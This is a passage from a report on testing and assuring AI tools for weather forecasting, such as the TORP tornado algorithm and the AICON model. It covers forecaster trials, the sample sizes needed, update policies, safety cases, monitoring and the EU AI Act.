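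In 2022, Flora and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without AI guidance based on the Warn-on-Forecast System. Each day, they randomly assigned two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants to each group, then used storm reports to score the danger areas the participants drew.

The National Weather Service forecasters with AI scored 20–25% higher for hail and wind than those without it, on a measure that rewards catching events without raising false alarms. Their tornado score was more than 50% higher, but the forecast periods had only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 for wind. The AI sometimes led forecasters to widen the danger area and sometimes to narrow it. On 3 May, the group with AI marked an area for severe wind nearly ten times as large as the other group's, and the larger area matched the reports much better. On 26 May, the group without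 AI marked an area six times as large as the AI group's, and the AI group's area was more accurate.

This is the best evidence of the three that AI guidance improves forecasters' decisions, though the decisions were outlooks, not warnings. The AI group also looked at more forecast products, so some of the improvement may have come from closer study of the weather. Only an honor system kept the control group from opening the AI guidance.

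| Study | What it measured | Group without the new tool or data | Deliberately wrong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinselman and colleagues | Warning decisions | Yes | No |
| Sandmæl and colleagues | Mainly opinions | No | No |
| Flora and colleagues | Forecast decisions and opinions | Yes | No |

The tools in the last two studies made mistakes, but neither study reports how often forecasters accepted those mistakes. Flora and colleagues noticed that when the group with AI forecast badly, so did the group without it. That could mean the AI rarely misled anyone, or that some days were hard for everybody. The researchers also suggest that participants may have trusted the AI too much. The trial of shared control over storm outlines recorded forecasters' actions, but not the share of wrong outlines they failed to correct.

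Researchers could test the tool's effect on forecasters' decisions by replaying the same storms for two groups, only one of which has the tool. The tool would be right about some storms, but it would give a low probability to one that produced a tornado and a high probability to one that was harmless. Some cases would have no tornado, and forecasters wouldn't learn the outcomes until they had finished. The researchers could then count the missed tornadoes and false warnings that the wrong guidance caused, and the errors that the right guidance prevented.

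### Running live, then in limited use

A replay uses data already collected and cleaned, but live running shows whether the tool still works when a radar fails, a file arrives late or a storm behaves in an unfamiliar way. Forecasters on shift shouldn't see the output at this stage, or their forecasts will no longer be independent of it. This happened with DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025.

Live trials can also reveal faults that don't show up in average errors. In the 2024 testbed experiment described by McGovern, AI models' seven-day forecasts changed more from run to run and day to day than the GFS's did. Such changes would matter to an emergency manager planning around a forecast even if the average error were small. The trial needs to last long enough to include the relevant weather, since a trial from September to March would include no summer thunderstorms.

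Only operational use can show how forecasters behave when a mistake could kill people. A weather service could begin by following the Copenhagen dispatch trial and randomly choosing the shifts on which forecasters see the tool. Comparing those shifts with the others would give a much better estimate of the tool's effect than asking forecasters whether they liked it. Before starting, the service should decide what would make it withdraw the tool, because agreeing on that will be harder after a missed tornado. The service would continue monitoring after full release.

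### How many events are enough

Suppose a weather service wants to be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 5% of tornadoes. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching $n$ independent tornadoes in a row would be $0.95^n$. The service needs enough tornadoes to make such a lucky streak unlikely:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 59$$

To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 5% of tornadoes, a service needs to test it on 59 tornadoes without a miss. If the tool misses one, the service needs 93 in total. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 without a miss. These numbers apply to each hazard separately, so showing a miss rate below 5% for each of five hazards would take at least 295 events.

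The events must also be independent. Twenty tornadoes from one outbreak count as fewer than 20 tests because they form in similar air and the same radar may observe many of them, so a fault that hides one could hide several. Twelve forecasters who each face five planted errors don't provide 60 independent tests either, since one careless forecaster could account for several misses.

Hurricanes provide even less evidence. The 2025 season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification. If a model caught about half of them, the 95% margin of error for its detection rate would be

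$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{23}} \approx 0.20$$

Its true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. It would take about four seasons like 2025 to narrow the margin of error to 10 points, and about 17 to narrow it to 5.

Comparing two models on the same episodes helps, but it can still leave too little evidence to choose between them. Suppose one model catches 12 of the 23 episodes and the other catches 15. If they disagree on only five, the second model got four of those right and the first got one. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so a service that switched models on this evidence could easily be responding to luck.

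### When the model changes

Frequent updates make the shortage of evidence worse, because results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. With one update a year, there would be about 23 episodes of rapid intensification to test each version on. If a version caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. With monthly updates during a six-month season, there would be about four episodes per version, and a version that caught all four could have a true miss rate as high as 53%.

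A weather service can't gather enough live evidence about a model that changes every month. It has to rely mainly on running the old and new versions on past events withheld from training. McGovern and colleagues' collection includes 98 tropical cyclones that made landfall, which is enough for a useful check if the developer has withheld them. Forecasters could concentrate on the storms where the two versions' forecasts differed substantially, and learn what had changed before the season began.

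The library would become less useful as a test each time a developer used the results to improve the model, because later versions would be more closely fitted to those storms. The service could slow this by reserving some cases for final approval and adding new storms after each season.

Which tests to repeat after an update depends on what changed. Changing an icon's color doesn't require scoring the algorithm on past tornadoes again, though it may affect which storm a forecaster examines first. But after the TORP evaluation, developers changed how the algorithm identifies rotation and extended it to other radar angles. Such changes can alter which storms it flags, so it needs to be scored again and, if the differences are large, tested in another replay. McGovern criticizes procedures that treat development as a straight line from research to operations, because they can make returning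 to an earlier stage look like failure.

For hurricane models, the simplest policy would be to freeze the operational version for the season and run any new version alongside it. This would give forecasters time to learn how one model behaves, but it could delay an improvement by months. ECMWF's August 2026 correction for hurricane winds, for example, would have waited until the following year. A service could allow exceptions for serious faults if the new version passed the library tests and the old one remained available in case the new one failed.

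## Which assurance methods suit operational forecasting?

Safety cases suit operational forecasting best, because a weather service that writes one has to state what a tool is for, what could go wrong and what evidence it has about each danger. Aviation's approach is stricter about training data and operating limits. It works best for systems that can switch off outside those limits, but a weather office has to keep issuing warnings even when a storm is unprecedented. Medicine offers independent trials and a way to agree on updates in advance. Little of this is compulsory for forecasters, and the EU's AI Act covers emergency dispatch but doesn't name weather forecasting.

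### What assurance adds to a test result

Suppose a test shows that TORP, the tornado probability algorithm, flagged 80% of last year's tornadoes. A forecast office would still need to know whether TORP does as well for storms far from the radar, what forecasters will see if the data stop arriving, and whether they will overlook the tornadoes it misses. Assurance means answering such questions for a stated use and keeping the answers up to date. The result is often a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

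The stated use matters because the same fault can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Göcke and colleagues found that AICON, the German weather service's AI model, produces unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points, mainly along coastlines. They didn't see the fault in the first 72 hours of the forecast, but it grew after that. It hardly matters to a forecaster in Munich predicting tomorrow's rain, but it could mislead someone preparing for floods on the Mediterranean coast five days ahead. Forecasters judged AICON favorably in a trial, but they focused on short-range forecasts near home, so the trial provides little evidence about how well AICON would predict Mediterranean floods.

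A safety case also has to cover system changes and failures. Last year's score may not apply to a new version of TORP, and forecasters need more than a score to know what to do when the radar goes down during a tornado outbreak.

### A safety case for a tornado-probability display

Suppose a forecast office wants to show TORP's probabilities beside its radar images. All the limits in this example are illustrative. The office starts with its top claim:

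> When trained forecasters use TORP to find storms that need a closer look, the number of tornadoes that strike without a warning does not increase, and the false alarm ratio rises by no more than two percentage points.

The claim compares TORP with the office's existing way of working, one of the bases Hawkins and colleagues suggest for deciding how much risk to accept. Forecasters should help set the limits. In their survey at the 2021 testbed, Harrison and colleagues found that forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably over what makes a new product succeed in operations.

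The office then lists the conditions under which it makes the claim:

- The storm is within 100 km of a working radar, because the beam rises with distance and can pass over rotation near the ground.
- The latest scan is less than six minutes old.
- Each forecaster is handling no more than five storms.
- Each forecaster has practiced on replays that include TORP's mistakes.
- TORP can add a storm to the forecaster's list but can't take one off.

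Next come the hazards, with a control for each.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed storm: TORP gives a tornadic storm a low probability | Forecaster screens every storm on radar | Miss rates by storm type and distance; replays with low scores for real tornadoes | TORP and the forecaster may miss the same storms |
| False alarm: hail or clutter produces a high probability | Forecaster checks the wind-velocity data before warning | Scores on storms without tornadoes, including hailstorms | Some "false alarms" may be unreported tornadoes |
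| Stale data: the probability comes from an old scan | Display shows the scan's age and hides the probability after six minutes | Deliberately delayed data in a test | The time stamp may be wrong |
| Lost feed: an empty map looks like a quiet one | Display says "no data" | A drill that times how long forecasters take to notice | Part of a scan may be missing |
| Over-reliance: forecasters stop looking at unflagged storms | Regular practice without TORP | Share of planted errors that forecasters catch | Reliance may grow after months of good advice |

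The first two controls depend on the same forecaster having time to look at the radar, so a busy night would weaken both at once. The operating conditions therefore include a limit on the number of storms.

Even a true top claim can hide new harm. Suppose the office replays 100 storms that produced tornadoes, with and without TORP.

| | Warned in time without TORP | Warned in time with TORP |
|---|---|---|
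| 90 storms that TORP scored high | 65 | 71 |
| 10 storms that TORP scored low | 5 | 2 |
| All 100 storms | 70 | 73 |

Overall, forecasters warn of three more tornadoes with TORP, so TORP meets this part of the claim. But they warn of three fewer among the storms it scored low. The safety case should give both figures and propose a way to reduce the harm. For instance, if forecasters screened the radar before looking at TORP, they might catch four of those ten low-scored storms instead of two.

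TORP's existing evaluations would provide only part of the evidence for this case, because they didn't measure how often forecasters accepted its mistakes. An office would have to measure that itself. Until then, the case would justify a limited trial at most, with a second forecaster watching the radar.

### What other fields require

| Method | What it requires | What transfers well | What transfers poorly |
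|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning safety case (AMLAS) | Safety requirements for the learned component, and an argument covering its data, training, testing and deployment | Suits tools that classify storms, such as TORP | Leaves most questions about the forecaster to other methods |
| Aviation's learning assurance | A defined operating domain, representative data, and evidence that performance carries over to new data | Asks for more proof where people rely more on the tool | Extreme weather doesn't stay inside a defined domain |
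| Clinical evaluation | Staged trials, tests at other sites, and agreed plans for updates | Randomized shifts and trials at other offices | Trials can take longer than the life of a model version |

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages. Developers first work out what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe, then turn this into measurable requirements. For TORP, "find dangerous storms" might become "give 95% of tornadic storms within 100 km a probability of at least 30%, five minutes before the tornado". The remaining stages cover data, training, testing on separate data, and deployment. If a test fails, developers may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

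Hawkins and colleagues want developers to consider automation bias when deciding how much to demand of the component. But AMLAS covers only the component, so an office could follow it closely and still know little about over-reliance. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system and its surroundings in eight stages, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. AMLAS also concentrates on models trained once on labeled examples, mainly to classify things, so it suits TORP better than it suits a language-model assistant.

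There is little evidence that following AMLAS makes a system safer. The 2021 version came out before its planned case studies. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, which suggests that the method is practical but doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

Aviation regulators reached a similar approach by starting from conventional software, for which engineers can write detailed requirements and check the code against them. A learned system gets its behavior from data, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance". This means checking that the data are complete and representative and that a model trained on them will perform adequately on operational data it hasn't seen (Aviation Today, 2021).

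That requires a clear definition of where the system will operate. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center call such definitions central to learning assurance but say developers have had no further guidance on writing them.

Forecasters would find it hard to respect such a boundary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car hands control to the driver when the light drops below a set level. A weather office could similarly hide a tool's output in conditions in which it hadn't been tested, but the office would still have to decide whether to issue a warning. Forecasters would then lose the tool in the most unusual storms, when they would most want help.

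EASA's rule about checking is easier to apply. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, EASA proposed that the required level of proof should rise with the risk. A researcher who uses TORP to pick out storms for a study and then examines each one at leisure could reasonably claim the exemption, but a forecaster who has 25 seconds to look at a flagged storm could not.

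The same paper divides AI into levels that roughly match the distinction between forecasters in the loop and over the loop. At level 1, AI assists a person, as TORP does. At level 2, it takes some actions automatically under human oversight, like the software that moved storm outlines in the PHI experiments. Level 3 systems, which would include fully automatic warnings, may need no intervention in real time. A weather service that moved TORP from level 1 to level 3 would need much stronger evidence, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

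Aviation's framework is unfinished. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a third version of its technical guidance, which adds level 3, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would write the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper doesn't list that proposal among its recent work.

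Clinical practice is closer to the work of a warning office because doctors, like forecasters, act on uncertain advice about individual cases. Evaluation often moves from past data to supervised use and then to a comparative trial. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a hospital spends six months trying out a system that diagnoses retinal disease, while clinicians make every decision and can override it. The Copenhagen dispatch trial went further by randomizing which alerts dispatchers saw.

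Testing at other hospitals matters because local practice affects the data. Hawkins and colleagues note that predictions of which COVID-19 patients will die in intensive care are highly sensitive to a hospital's criteria for admitting them, which vary with demand. Different X-ray machines can also affect a cancer-screening system. Weather offices also differ in terrain, radar coverage and how reliably people report tornadoes. An office in Alabama should therefore want test results for Alabama storms, ideally from someone other than the developer.

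Weather forecasts are easier to check than medical predictions, partly because forecasters often learn within days whether a forecast was right. If an AI correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate, treatment may prevent it, and the prediction will then look like a false alarm. Forecasts don't have this problem because they don't change the weather, even when a warning saves lives. Weather services can therefore score huge numbers of ordinary forecasts every day, but they have to wait years for enough of the worst storms to judge how well those are forecast.

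### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical device regulation also partly addresses the problem of frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device include in its application a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and how it will deal with the risks. The maker can then release updates that stay within the plan without applying again.

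A weather service could make a similar agreement with the developer of a tool:

| Change | Check before release | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| New colors or layout | A short trial with forecasters | Office manager |
| Same design, retrained on newer data | Past storms withheld from training, with a limit on any loss for each hazard | Service's verification team |
| New inputs or a new way of detecting storms | Past storms, new replays and a revised safety case | Service's safety board |
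| Urgent repair during the season | Past storms, with the old version ready to restore | Duty manager, with a full review afterwards |

Limits for each hazard matter because a better average could hide worse tornado detection. The service should also compare each version with the one it originally approved. If the plan allows detection to fall by up to one percentage point per update, a tool that started at 85% could reach 79% after six updates, even though each one passed a comparison with the previous version.

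Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for each update, including tests inside the complete system. These system tests can catch faults that testing the model alone would miss, such as a new version that runs too slowly for a five-minute pass. The plan should also require developers to tell forecasters about each update, because forecasters may otherwise keep correcting for a bias that no longer exists.

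### Catching problems during use

One way to catch problems is to alert forecasters when the inputs lie far from the training data. Checking each measurement separately isn't enough, because each can look ordinary when the combination does not. Suppose two radar measurements have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so they usually rise and fall together. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their distances from average in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation, one common measure of how unusual a storm is would be

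$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A storm with both measurements two standard deviations above average gives $D \approx 2.1$. If one measurement is two deviations above and the other two below, $D \approx 8.9$, and the display could mark the storm as unfamiliar.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend statistical monitoring of inputs, and Nath has proposed automatic flags for AI weather models, but there is little evidence yet that either would help a forecaster. An input's distance from the training data does not determine whether the model will be wrong. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain fairly well, while hail can cause errors in TORP by resembling familiar rotation.

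Flags could also add to the false alarms. Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 storms in 10,000, and a monitor flags half of those errors but also 5% of the storms the tool gets right. That makes 50 useful flags and 495 useless ones. Only about one flag in 11 points to an error, so forecasters might soon ignore them.

Other problems develop slowly, because a tool's performance can drift when the climate, the radar or its software changes. If storms that TORP scores at 40% used to produce tornadoes 40% of the time, but only 28 of the latest 100 did, someone should investigate, because a shortfall that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Seven tornadoes from 25 storms is also a rate of 28%, but chance would produce a result that low about 15% of the time. One office may need years to collect 100 such storms, so the service should pool results from many offices. It should also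 monitor the tool's inputs, where a sudden drop in measured rotation after a radar upgrade would show up within days.

Routine scoring can find faults that forecasters need to know about, as it did with ECMWF's AI forecasts of hurricane intensity. That case is fairly good evidence for monitoring, though the correction did not come until the following season.

Independent guidance can reveal a problem sooner. When Typhoon Sinlaku was still fairly weak, on 9 and 10 April 2026, AICON predicted its track better than ICON, the German service's physics-based model. Over the next two days the storm intensified rapidly and that advantage disappeared. Göcke and colleagues report that part of AICON's track in the 12 April forecast lay outside the range of ICON's ensemble. A forecaster comparing the two could see that something unusual was happening, which AICON's forecast alone would not have shown.

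Comparing AICON with ICON can't reveal every AICON error, because AICON starts each forecast from ICON's analysis of current conditions. If that analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, both models start with the same error. The German service also couldn't retire the whole ICON system without giving AICON another analysis to start from. The National Hurricane Center has a wider range of guidance, which probably helped it discount the GFS's poor track forecasts in 2025.

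When monitoring finds a fault, forecasters need a fallback they can use immediately. If TORP's feed fails, the display should remove the old probabilities and the office should return to screening storms on radar alone. That takes more time per storm, so a forecaster who was managing eight storms might cover only five. The office would have to bring in a colleague or hand some counties to a neighboring office. It should rehearse the fallback before the season, since the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that unaided performance may decline.

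After an event, reviewers need a record of the advice and what the forecaster did with it. A useful log would include the tool's version, the time of the radar scan, the probability on the screen, the forecaster's decision and, if there was time to note it, the reason. The service has to save the tool's output, because rerunning an AI model may not reproduce it exactly. Göcke and colleagues gave up exact reproducibility for AICON because the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

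In the PHI experiments, such records showed how much forecasters' use of automation changed from year to year. A count of overrides doesn't show whether a forecaster is careful or just stubborn, so to judge whether overrides help, a service would have to match them with outcomes and also look at cases where the forecaster didn't override wrong advice.

Incident reviews should include near misses. If TORP gives a storm a 5% chance of producing a tornado, but a forecaster warns anyway and a tornado follows, the office's scores will look fine. On a busier night, the same fault could leave a town without a warning. The review could add the storm to the training replays. Reviewers should not treat a reasonable override as misconduct just because it turned out badly, or forecasters will learn to follow the tool whenever they are unsure.

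### What weather services require

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, says rigorous verification of AI models is essential before operational use, but it has not settled on a common test. Its experts are developing ways to compare AI, physics-based and hybrid systems on skill, physical consistency and robustness across regions and events. WMO's *AI for Seamless Numerical Weather-Climate Prediction* notes that AI models need frequent updates, so any common test will have to be easy to repeat.

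In October 2025, WMO's members adopted a call for cooperation on AI that stresses standardization and the importance of national weather services as the single official voice (WMO, 2025). Having a single voice protects the public from conflicting official warnings, but it doesn't help a service decide when an AI tool is good enough to use in preparing them.

Individual services therefore decide for themselves. The German service ran AICON around the clock for six months before approving it for operational use. Göcke and colleagues describe what that involved:

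- Developers rewrote the code that runs the model to remove unused features, and a second person checked most changes.
- They packaged the model with all the software it depends on, so that it would behave consistently on different machines and operators could track versions.
- The service arranged backup systems, spare computing capacity, continuous monitoring and instructions for dealing with faults.
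- Verification staff compared forecasts with observations, while forecasters judged them in daily work.

This procedure is thorough, especially for delays and outages, which accuracy scores don't measure. It is less complete as a safety case, because the forecasters' evaluation was not quantitative and Göcke and colleagues don't report testing how forecasters would handle a seriously wrong AICON forecast. Germany's weather warnings are now based partly on AICON, although its developers know that it underestimates tropical cyclones and tends to underpredict strong winds. Keeping ICON available is therefore an important safeguard.

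In the US National Weather Service interview, Hogsett gives no pass mark for the National Hurricane Center's tests of AI models and doesn't say what would make the center withdraw a model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify by being a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also qualify by having one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

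The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not weather forecasting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss point 5(d), which covers emergency calls and dispatch. A system like the one in the Copenhagen trial would probably be high-risk, because it assesses emergency calls while dispatchers decide what to do.

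According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, but high-risk systems must have it. Under Article 14 of the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Awareness alone doesn't prevent automation bias, so a dispatch service would still have to count the errors that dispatchers caught.

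These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the date, partly because technical standards were late, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had come out by October. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for some systems, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

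Forecasts for aviation could eventually face separate requirements, because EU aviation law also regulates organizations that supply weather information to air traffic. For other forecasts, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. For example, a model that predicts which streets will flood probably isn't high-risk if a weather service uses it to prepare public warnings. The same model, with the same errors, probably is high-risk if a company sells it to fire services to decide where to send boats first.
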